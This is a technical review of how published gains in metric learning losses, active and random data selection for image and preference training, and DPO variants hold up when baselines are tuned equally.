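Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimiser, the same learning rate for the network and batches of 32 images throughout. They defend this by saying that no theory predicts that a different choice would favour one loss over another. This is a weak argument, because a loss may need a different learning rate even if no theory predicts it.

Later experiments give some support to the 2020 re-run's learning rate of 0.000001. Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025), in *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, searched over learning rates for 34 losses with the newer DINOv2 as the backbone. They found that a poor rate ruins the results, but that 0.000001 works well on average. Classification losses have an extra layer that needs a far higher rate, and the 2020 search had tuned that rate separately.

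The batch size is a more serious problem, as Musgrave and colleagues acknowledge. Contrastive and triplet losses learn from pairs within the batch, and a batch of 32 images contains only 496 pairs, while a batch of 256 contains 32,640. When the team repeated the CUB200 experiment with batches of 256, the results were roughly the same, except that FastAP, a 2019 loss that had been the weakest method on that dataset, now performed about as well as the others. They did not repeat the experiment on the other two datasets, where the contrastive loss had trailed.

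Larger batches might reduce the surviving gains on Cars196 and Stanford Online Products, where classification losses scored highest. Berton and colleagues found that pair-based losses overtake classification losses at batches of about 256 to 512. But the multi-similarity loss, which is pair-based, also beat the contrastive loss on Cars196 by 3.4 points with the same small batches.

Giving each loss 50 trials may also have slightly favored the older ones. The contrastive loss has two settings to search over and the triplet loss has one, while SoftTriple, a 2019 loss, has five. Fifty trials search five settings much less thoroughly than one or two. SoftTriple still scored 84.5% on Cars196 and 76.1% on Stanford Online Products, so any disadvantage was probably small.

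### Where the re-runs disagree

Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, compared 14 losses in the same year. They used ResNet-50 and embeddings of 128 numbers, averaged five runs, and tuned each loss with a small grid search around its published settings. They too concluded that the losses are much closer than the literature suggests. But the two teams disagree about the margin loss, a 2017 variant of the contrastive loss in which training also adjusts the boundary between near and far. These are the scores with embeddings of 128 numbers:

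| Re-run and loss | CUB200 | Cars196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musgrave and colleagues, contrastive | 59.7% | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| Musgrave and colleagues, margin | 54.8% | 68.2% | 65.8% |
| Roth and colleagues, contrastive | 61.5% | 75.8% | 73.2% |
| Roth and colleagues, margin | 63.1% | 79.9% | 78.4% |
| Roth and colleagues, triplet, random sampling | 58.5% | 70.6% | 67.9% |
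| Roth and colleagues, triplet, distance-weighted sampling | 62.9% | 79.1% | 77.4% |

Each team probably put one of the losses at a disadvantage. The margin loss was originally proposed together with distance-weighted sampling, which picks images of other classes at a wide range of distances from the anchor. Musgrave and colleagues left that sampling out to compare losses. Roth and colleagues included it but set the contrastive margin m₂ to 1, while the longer search by Musgrave and colleagues had found the best values between 0.38 and 0.54.

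The last two rows suggest that the 2017 gain came mostly from how examples were chosen within the batch, rather than from the new margin loss. In this re-run, switching the triplet loss from random to distance-weighted sampling raised its accuracy by 4 to 10 points. With that sampling, the margin loss was only 0.2 to 1.0 points better than the triplet loss.

In both re-runs, normalised softmax, a plain classification loss, beat the contrastive loss on Cars196 and Stanford Online Products. The margins were 1.4 and 2.6 points for Musgrave and colleagues, and 3.1 and 3.7 points for Roth and colleagues.

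Fehérvári and colleagues had found larger gains a year earlier. They tuned 12 methods by grid search with batches of 120, mostly with embeddings of 64 numbers, and did not include the contrastive loss. Their oldest baseline was the triplet loss with semi-hard mining, which picks images of other classes that are only slightly farther from the anchor than the image of the anchor's own class. Its score rose from a published 42.6% to 50.9% on CUB200 and from 51.5% to 60.9% on Cars196. Normalised softmax, the best method, scored 58.3% and 77.0%. Its lead over the triplet loss therefore shrank from a published 13 points to 7 on CUB200, and from 30 to 16 on Cars196.

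Better sampling would probably have narrowed the newer method's 16-point lead. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, the triplet loss did 6.6 points worse on Cars196 with semi-hard mining than with distance-weighted sampling. Fehérvári and colleagues also had normalised softmax produce 2,048 numbers per image and reduced each to one bit, so its embeddings took up the same storage as 64 ordinary numbers.

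Their results also show that a method's ranking can depend heavily on the backbone. On CUB200, the margin loss ranked ninth of 12 methods with BN-Inception and second with ResNet-50. According to Musgrave and colleagues, neither this study nor the one by Roth and colleagues dealt with tuning on the test set. Musgrave and colleagues found that their own longer search brought the losses closer together.

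### A recent case for the triplet loss

*Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (Zeng, 2025) recommends the triplet loss for telling similar classes apart. The triplet loss scored 34.2% on CUB200 and 29.8% on Cars196, against 31.5% and 25.4% for the contrastive loss. Zeng attributes the difference to how the losses arrange embeddings within a class. The contrastive loss packs them tightly, which may blur fine distinctions, while the triplet loss leaves more variety.

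The comparison used a margin of 1 and the same learning rate for both losses, with no reported tuning of either. A margin of 1 is not equivalent in the two losses, because it is a distance in the contrastive loss and a difference between two squared distances in the triplet loss. The image counts match the datasets' original splits, in which every class appears in both training and test images, so the experiment does not seem to have tested unseen classes.

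The result did not hold in a follow-up, *Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven losses with a larger batch, a lower learning rate, longer training and a different final part of the network. The contrastive loss now led the triplet loss on CUB200 by 51.4% to 46.4%, and the two were nearly equal on Cars196, at 31.6% and 31.7%. On CIFAR-10, the triplet loss's lead of almost 8 points disappeared. The new settings raised the contrastive loss's score on CUB200 by 20 points, about seven times the difference between the losses in the first comparison.

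Zeng and colleagues say they tuned the margin on validation data, but they give its value as both 1 and 2. They recommend the triplet loss for fine-grained retrieval, even though the contrastive loss scored best of the seven losses on the bird species.

A modified loss is easier to judge when the same paper also tests the unmodified version. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (DeMoor and Prevost, 2024) reports a top-1 accuracy of 72.5% for its modified softmax loss and 66.3% for ProxyNCA++, a related earlier method. The unmodified softmax loss scored 69.4% in the same test, so half of the 6.2-point lead over ProxyNCA++ did not depend on the modification.

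### Accuracy with fewer training classes

Berton and colleagues tested data efficiency more directly by removing classes from the training set. They kept the 12 best of their 34 losses and trained each on four datasets, varying the share of training classes. Some losses started with higher accuracy than others, but accuracy fell at about the same rate for all 12 as classes were removed.

They also found that the choice of loss matters little on CUB200 and Cars196 when the backbone is as strong as DINOv2. On CUB200, the pretrained network did about as well without metric learning as after fine-tuning.

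They advise people who build such datasets to label more images rather than label them more carefully. This advice rests partly on an experiment in which random labels on 32% of the training images hardly affected accuracy on CUB200 and Cars196. The CUB200 result is weak support, because even correct labels bring almost no benefit on that dataset, so wrong ones can do little visible harm.

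## Choosing which examples to label or train on, compared with choosing at random

If a model learns more from some examples than from others, choosing those examples should improve results on a small label budget. Random selection is still a strong baseline because it takes almost no work and gives a sample that resembles the whole pool. In image classification, better training erased or shrank most of the gains from older selection methods. In alignment training, many selection methods do no better than random, and some do worse, but a few have shown large gains.

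### Uncertainty and diversity

In active learning, a model's predictions help decide which examples people label. A team trains the model on a small labelled set, scores the unlabelled examples, has people label the highest-scoring batch, and retrains. It repeats this until the label budget runs out.

Uncertainty-based methods give high scores to examples with unclear predictions. One such score is the entropy of the prediction. Another comes from training several networks and taking the fraction that don't predict the most popular class, which is 0.4 when five networks split three to two. A method called BALD gets a similar measure of disagreement from a single network by switching off random parts of it, a technique known as dropout.

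The most uncertain images may be nearly identical, so labelling all of them would waste effort. Diversity-based methods choose images that differ from each other. The core-set method repeatedly picks the image whose features are farthest from those of every image already picked. BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity. It uses the network's prediction for each image as a provisional label and computes how training on that label would change the network. Uncertain images produce larger changes, and BADGE picks images whose changes are large and differ from each other.

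### Images under better training

*Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) re-ran four selection methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, starting with 5,000 random labels and adding 2,500 in each of six rounds. Without data augmentation, all four methods beat random selection on CIFAR-10. The best, which trains an extra module to predict the network's error on each image, led by 3.2 points. With modern augmentation, every method improved greatly and the four finished within 0.4 points of each other. On CIFAR-100, augmentation reduced the best method's 1.4-point lead to an insignificant difference, and some methods fell below random selection.

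Active learning requires a pool of unlabelled images, so a team that uses it could also train on that pool. Mittal and colleagues did this with a form of consistency training. With 5,000 randomly selected images labelled, it nearly matched the selection methods with 20,000 labels and ordinary training. Combining it with selection added at most 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and the selection method with that gain struggled to match random selection on CIFAR-100. With much smaller budgets, starting from 250 labels on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100, semi-supervised training with randomly selected labels did best on both datasets.

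Mittal and colleagues tested selection on a slow labelling task, where it might be expected to help more. Annotators outline every object in an image, which takes about 33 clicks. With ordinary training, entropy-based selection beat random selection by 1.1 points. Semi-supervised training then raised the score for random selection by 4.1 points, and no selection method beat it. The team suspects that selection distorts the training sample enough to outweigh the benefit of more informative images, but it did not test this.

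In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) ran a broader comparison with more careful tuning. They tested entropy, BALD, core-set and BADGE on five datasets, three of which had some classes much rarer than others. For most datasets, the starting budgets were 5, 25 and 100 labels per class. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and augmentation once for each starting budget and used those settings for every selection method.

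Tuning alone let a network reach roughly 44% accuracy with 200 labels, a fifth of the 1,000 an earlier study had needed. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tuned training with random selection also beat the published scores of several recent selection methods. But tuning needed validation labels, five times as many as the starting budget, which is 250 labels for ten classes and the smallest budget. If the earlier study used no validation labels, counting these 250 reduces the saving from a factor of 5 to a little over 2.

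In the equal-tuning comparison, selection still helped consistently on datasets with rare classes, even with few labels. Random selection gives a class that makes up 1% of the pool only about one label in a hundred, yet Lüth and colleagues used test scores that count all classes equally. The gains over random selection were generally smaller when they first pretrained the network on the unlabelled images or used semi-supervised training. BADGE matched or beat random selection in every setting, but Entropy and BALD each did worse than random selection in some tests on one of the datasets with rare classes.

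The two studies disagree about whether semi-supervised training makes selection unnecessary. Lüth and colleagues found that FixMatch helped considerably only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kind of data on which researchers develop such methods. It did not help on their more realistic datasets, where selection did help. They acknowledge that a small network and shortened training may have worsened FixMatch's results, but even with those limits it took about 80 times as long as ordinary training.

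### Typical images for very small budgets

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* that small and large labelling budgets call for opposite strategies, with typical examples labelled first and confusing ones only later. Their method, TypiClust, learns features from the unlabelled images, groups the images into as many clusters as there are labels available, and picks the most typical image in each cluster. The closer an image's 20 nearest neighbours are on average, the more typical it is.

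With ten labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen this way, a semi-supervised method related to FixMatch reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 percentage points higher than with random selection. The uncertainty-based and diversity-based methods tested did not beat random selection at this scale.

Much of the gain probably comes from covering all the classes. Ten random images from ten equally common classes miss 3.5 classes on average, and a network cannot learn the name of a class without a label for it. But TypiClust also did much better than random selection with the same number of labels per class. This result fits the earlier FixMatch experiments, in which typical images gave much better results than unusual ones. TypiClust can find typical images without labels.

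A simple model shows why the best strategy could change with the budget. Suppose 80% of examples are easy and 20% are hard, and a hard example's label reduces error only a tenth as fast as an easy one's. If error falls exponentially and m labels are spread at random, the total error is

0.8·e^(−0.8m) + 0.2·e^(−0.02m)

where m is in arbitrary units. One more easy label reduces this by about 0.8·e^(−0.8m), and one more hard label by 0.02·e^(−0.02m). Easy labels are worth more until m reaches ln(40)/0.78, or about 4.7, and hard labels are worth more after that. The switch depends on the shape of the curve, however. If error follows a pure power law from the start, the same calculation favours hard examples at every budget.

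The experiments support the switch more directly. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty-based methods fail with few labels only because a barely trained network estimates uncertainty badly. When they used estimates from a network trained on all of CIFAR-10, choosing the most uncertain images did even worse. With larger budgets, TypiClust fell behind other methods.

### Preference pairs from a single model

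*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a method for choosing which pairs of answers to label during online training. At each step, the language model wrote several new answers to each prompt, the selection rule picked pairs, and a judge model labelled them. The language model then trained on the labelled pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

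The selection method first kept the prompts for which the model's answers had the highest entropy, then the pairs whose two answers differed most in the score implied by the model's own probabilities. Oh and colleagues tested four models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with judges ranging from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. They ran each combination with three seeds and used the same label budget and training settings for both selection methods.

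They measured the win rate against the model as it was before preference training, and also the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. These are six of the 27 comparisons:

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
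| Harmlessness, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but this understates the results with GPT-5 judges, where random selection led in all six comparisons by 3 to 19 points. When GPT-5 itself was the judge, active selection left the model no better than before preference training.

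On the harmlessness task, with two of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 and 12 points of benchmark accuracy with random selection but almost none with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may stabilise fragile models. However, active selection led to similar average losses in three settings on the instruction-following task, which makes this less certain. Across all 27 comparisons, losses of this size occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. The spreads suggest that usually only one run in three collapsed, so the difference may be due to chance.

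Win rates can also be misleading when a model collapses. In one Gemma-2B run, the model gave empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts after 500 training steps, yet the judge preferred it to the original model in more than 70% of comparisons.

Active selection did not improve the results, which is a stronger objection to it than the extra computing time. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection, but the extra three minutes would be worthwhile if they saved many human labels at over a dollar each.

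The study tested only one selection method, on small models and two sources of prompts, and judge models supplied all the labels. It compared methods at a fixed number of labels, so it does not measure how many labels selection could save. Other selection methods or much larger models could give different results.

### Pairs with a clear quality gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found large gains with a more varied pool of answers. Thirty language models from 12 families answered each prompt. An ensemble of small reward networks estimated how good each answer was and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection method then picked two answers, a judge model labelled the pair, and the ensemble trained on all the labels so far.

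The paper compares three older methods with two of its own. Of the older methods, InfoMax picks the pair of answers whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws two random sets of plausible scores from the ensemble's estimates and picks the top answer in each. MaxMinLCB also looks for strong answers but uses cautious estimates. The two new methods look for a clear difference in quality. DRTS picks the best answer under one random draw and the worst under another, and DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest quality gap under optimistic assumptions.

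The team used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model:

| How the pair is chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | +2.3 | +22.4 |
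| MaxMinLCB | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, no labels | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the fine-tuned model and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, all three older methods did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good answers, but a model learns little about what makes one answer better from a pair in which both are good. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs, using at most a sixth as many labels. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

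The method in the last row of the table complicates the case for active learning. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. It needs no labels, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model, so much of the benefit of DRTS and DeltaUCB may come from the quality gap between the paired answers rather than from estimating uncertainty. But the label-free pairs produced a poor reward model, and their advantage did not carry over to two other preference-training methods, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

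More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection in fine-tuning comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a judge model. The method needs fewer labels, but generating 30 answers per prompt takes a lot of computing. The team suggests querying fewer models as a next step.

This study may have found gains where Oh and colleagues did not because its answers were more varied. Both methods looked for a gap between answers, but Oh and colleagues took both answers from the same model, which leaves less difference in quality to find. They also measured the gap with the model's own probabilities instead of a separately trained reward model. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

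For reward models, whether active selection beats random selection also depends on how the method estimates uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two using five uncertainty estimation methods. Active selection was significantly better with three of them, including ensembles, but not with dropout. With the paper's own method, it only matched random selection. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on human preference data and found that choosing examples for broad coverage worked well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. A method that combined the two criteria did better than either. The change between early and late results resembles the switch between small and large budgets in image classification.

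### Small subsets of existing preference data

A team may also have more labelled pairs than it wants to train on. Selecting among them saves training time and may limit side effects, but it doesn't reduce the labelling needed. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 5% subsets of a human preference dataset chosen in different ways. They measured alignment as the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

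On harmlessness, training on the full dataset raised the Llama model's alignment score from 45.3% to 53.9%, and training on a random 5% raised it about four-fifths as much, to 52.3%. On helpfulness, the random 5% gave the Qwen model less than three-fifths of the gain from the full dataset.

For the Llama model on harmlessness, six methods designed for selecting example answers scored between 49.2% and 51.8%, below random selection. Two methods designed for selecting preference pairs scored 54.6% and 55.0%. The paper's own method, BAlign, scored 56.1%, higher than training on the full dataset. BAlign avoids pairs in which the answers differ greatly in length or in the probability the original model assigns them. It also avoids pairs whose wording resembles general benchmark questions.

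Kim and colleagues present BAlign mainly as a way to preserve general abilities, but most of that benefit came from training on less data. Training on the full dataset lowered the Llama model's average on five general benchmarks by 5.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for the random subset and 0.9 for BAlign. BAlign's higher alignment score is better evidence for the method, though the team tuned three of its settings for each model on validation data, and random selection has no settings to tune.

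### The claim that 1,000 example answers are enough

In *LIMA*, the best-known case for careful selection in supervised fine-tuning, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from online forums and how-to guides, filtering for quality and variety, and wrote most of the rest in a consistent style. They argue that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering.

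Human raters compared answers to 300 prompts and generally preferred LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

This does not establish a 52-fold saving from selection. The two training sets differed in source, style and quality as well as size, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 unfiltered examples. A smaller experiment comes closer to a comparison with random selection. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. A judge model rated the first about half a point higher on a six-point scale. Filtering therefore helped, but the experiment does not show how many more unfiltered examples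 would have made up the difference.

*LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) re-tested LIMA's claim on two open models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. It compared training on LIMA's 1,000 examples with training on two instruction datasets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, the models trained on LIMA did better, so the claim survived on the kind of test for which Zhou and colleagues had made it. On 34 standard benchmarks, many of them with short factual questions, the same models did worse than those trained on the larger datasets.

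Jha and colleagues then drew random subsets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the larger datasets. Models trained on these subsets matched those trained on the full datasets on the benchmarks but did poorly when GPT-4 judged their answers. Training on 1,000 such examples plus LIMA's 1,000 gave good results on both. A small dataset was therefore enough for each kind of test if its examples resembled that test, with short factual answers for the benchmarks and long, open-ended ones for GPT-4. Random selection was enough for the benchmarks.

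### Selecting from millions of example answers

Many methods try to automate what Zhou and colleagues did by hand. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested several by using each to select 10,000 examples from large pools. No method consistently beat the average of five random draws by more than one point. Most scored within the range of the random draws, and a few scored below the worst one. *Chasing Random* (2024) also found that selection methods did not consistently beat random selection when the dataset, budget or benchmark changed.

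Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found an exception. They selected from a pool of 5.8 million examples and tested a 7-billion-parameter model on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and open-ended chat. The successful method, RDS+, starts from tens or hundreds of examples that represent the target tasks. It runs the model on these and on every example in the pool. Then, for each task in turn, it picks the pool examples that produce the most similar internal features in the model.

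These are the average scores after training on 326,000 selected examples:

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random, from the pool as it is | 44.5 |
| Random, spread evenly across sources | 47.5 |
| Examples with the highest prediction error | 36.6 |
| Examples with medium prediction error | 41.3 |
| Ratio of errors with and without the question | 35.7 |
| Similarity by a separate text model, GTR | 48.0 |
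| Similarity by a separate text model, NV-Embed | 45.3 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |
| Mixture chosen by people | 49.5 |

The choice of random baseline matters because a few sources dominate the pool. Drawing evenly from all sources raised the score by 3 points over plain random selection, which is nearly half of RDS+'s lead. RDS+ still beat this stronger baseline, and it kept a lead at every size tested. With 326,000 examples, it matched training on the entire pool, which scored 50.8. RDS+ therefore reduced the training data needed by a factor of up to 18, but it did not reduce the work of writing answers, since the examples already had them.

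RDS+ also has to process the whole pool before training starts. Ivison and colleagues found that, for the same total computing, RDS+ beat training on a larger random sample only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more.

Unlike random selection, RDS+ used examples from the tasks it was later tested on. This is reasonable for someone who knows what the model will be used for, but the gain may not extend to unknown tasks. When the team instead used prompts from Arena Hard, a separate set of difficult requests, RDS+ still scored 50.4. With ordinary chat conversations, it scored 47.8, about the same as evenly balanced random selection. On a newer pool and model, RDS+ scored 76.1 with examples from the test tasks, compared with 74.7 for random selection. With the Arena Hard prompts, it scored 67.3, more than 7 points below random selection.

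### Conditions in which selection has helped

The clearest gains came where the pool was uneven in some way that a selection method could detect:

| Condition | Examples chosen | Gain over random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Image datasets with rare classes | Uncertain and varied images (BADGE) | Consistent, but varies by dataset |
| Ten labels for ten image classes | A typical image from each cluster | 39.4 points of accuracy |
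| Answers from 30 different models | Pairs with a large predicted quality gap | 7 to 8 points after fine-tuning |
| 5% of a preference dataset, Llama, harmlessness | Pairs with low predicted side effects | 3.8 points of alignment score |
| Millions of example answers, known target tasks | Examples similar to those tasks | 3.4 points over even random selection |

Someone with a new dataset cannot easily check which method will work on it, because comparing methods would mean labelling the different examples each one chooses. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. The method has to be chosen using earlier results from similar data and budgets, so its worst results matter as much as its average. That favours methods such as BADGE, which never fell below random selection in their tests, over methods that sometimes beat random selection by more but can also waste labels.

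## Preference-training methods compared under equal tuning

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method used in several of the selection experiments, dates from 2023, and researchers have since published more than 20 variants. When one team tuned DPO and seven variants separately on an 8-billion-parameter model, three variants performed about as well as DPO and four did worse. Reinforcement learning, the more complicated method that DPO replaces, may still be better on hard tasks.

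### How DPO learns from a pair

Reinforcement learning from human feedback balances the reward model's scores against a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. A setting called β fixes the size of the penalty. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain, the ideal solution has a simple form. If the reference model gives answer y the probability π₀(y) and the reward model gives it the score s(y), the ideal model gives it the probability

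π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(s(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives s(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Since preferences depend only on the difference between two scores, Z drops out. DPO therefore needs no reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is

−log σ(βm), with m = log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to log 4, or 1.39. The loss falls to 0.22 if β is 1, but only to 0.63 if β is 0.1.

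A pair's remaining influence on the model depends on the factor σ(−βm), which *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the learning signal. It starts at 0.5 and, in the example, drops to 0.2 with β = 1 but only to 0.47 with β = 0.1. To bring it down to 0.2 with the smaller β, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to change by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token in a 200-token answer 7% more probable is enough. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its reference.

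### What the variants change

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (m − 1/(2β))², which gives m a fixed target so that it does not keep growing. SimPO drops the reference model, divides each answer's log-probability by its length, and sets a target margin γ for the preferred answer's lead. ORPO also needs no reference model. It compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the two answers and adds this term to the supervised fine-tuning loss, which merges the two training stages into one. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs.

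ASFT uses odds, as ORPO does, but scores each answer separately, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero also score each answer separately, but relative to the reference model, as DPO does.

The losses differ in how much tuning they need. In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted one hyperparameter each in the DPO and IPO losses, two in SimPO and three in KTO. They also found that SimPO's results depend heavily on its margin term, γ, and vary from model to model.

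### Eight losses in one pipeline

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (ICML 2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared DPO and seven variants using the same two training stages. This is the closest counterpart in alignment to the image re-runs. They first trained a Llama model on 207,865 example conversations from the UltraChat dataset, then on 61,135 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each loss, they planned to search at least six values of β and four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

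ORPO and ASFT both improved when modified to fit this pipeline. In a preliminary experiment, ORPO's win rate rose from 14.8% in its original one-stage form to 24.1% with a separate fine-tuning stage first, about level with DPO's 23.4%. ASFT rose from 14.5% to 16.4%. Neither loss originally had a β parameter, and adding and tuning one in the main pipeline gained another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Some of the newer methods had therefore been running below their potential too, whereas in the image re-runs better treatment mostly helped the old baseline.

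The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. With Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning alone won 10.3% of comparisons after a correction for answer length. DPO raised this to 26.8%, SimPO to 27.7%, IPO to 28.2% and ORPO to 28.3%, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points. The losses that score each answer separately did worse, with APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO at about 23.2% and ASFT at 20.8%.

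The methods fell into the same two groups on a second benchmark, ArenaHard. The four losses that compare answers scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the other four between 13.5% and 17.3%, with margins of error of up to 2 points either way. The first group also did better in a further test with a different judge, Kimi K2.5.

The differences nearly disappeared in easier and harder conditions. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, all eight methods scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO scored highest. When the same model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, its summaries won 90% to 93% of comparisons with reference summaries under seven of the methods, and 87% under ASFT.

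Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested the methods on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers without a judge. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, DPO and ORPO averaged 32.8% over six tests, IPO 32.3% and SimPO 31.5%, while the losses that score each answer on its own averaged about 31%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the two groups' scores overlapped. DPO had the highest average at both sizes, though its lead over ORPO was negligible at the larger size.

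SimPO, IPO and ORPO no longer had a clear advantage over DPO when all the methods were tuned equally. The other four fell behind DPO on the larger Llama model.

### How equal the tuning was

The search was not quite equal. On the 8B model, SimPO got only seven runs, because the team fixed its learning rate and the ratio of γ to β in advance, and it might have improved a little with more. DPO got 18, because the team skipped the lowest learning rate after seeing scores fall as the rate decreased. The four losses that did worse got 24 to 36 runs each, so a lack of tuning does not explain their lower scores.

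Each method's AlpacaEval score is also the highest from its own search, so selecting runs by their test scores has inflated all of them. The average of each method's three best runs is less affected by luck. On that measure, IPO scored 27.1%, SimPO 27.0%, DPO 26.2% and ORPO 25.7%. ORPO drops from first to fourth, but all four still score higher than the other methods. The team trained each setting only once, so the standard errors leave out variation between training runs, and a difference of one or two points among the top four is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

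### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

A loss that compares answers depends only on the difference between their scores. If the preferred answer's score s(w) is 1 and the rejected answer's score s(l) is 0, adding 3 to both does not change the loss. The same shift raises ASFT's loss, −log σ(s(w)) − log σ(−s(l)), from 1.0 to 3.1, so training pushes the scores back down even though the ranking is already right.

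Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a loss that scores answers alone wastes capacity. Some prompts have mostly good answers in the data and others mostly poor ones, and such a loss uses some of the network's capacity to remove these differences as well as to learn which answer is better. They tested this on tiny networks with artificial data, averaging 1,000 runs per condition. Without differences between prompts, all the losses ranked answers equally well. With them, the losses that compare answers ranked them better at intermediate network sizes, and the gap closed once the network was large enough to both remove these differences and learn the ranking. The pattern resembles the language-model results, where the methods differed on the 8B model's varied tasks but hardly at all on summarisation, though this does not prove that the cause is the same.

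### Fewer example answers before preference training

In the same project, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning data the preference methods need. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on seven portions of UltraChat, from 1% to 100%, and then applied every preference method with all the preference pairs. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5% to 10% of the conversations (about 10,000 to 21,000). No method did as well when it started from the model without fine-tuning.

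This suggests a 10- to 20-fold reduction in the example conversations needed, and it doesn't depend on a favoured method, since the competing losses share it. But the result covers only one fine-tuning dataset, one model and one judge-based score, and it doesn't show whether fewer preference pairs would be enough. For the best methods, the 5% allowance equals about 1.4 points, as large as the whole spread among the leading four. Where the curve is flat, accepting a slightly lower score greatly reduces the data needed.

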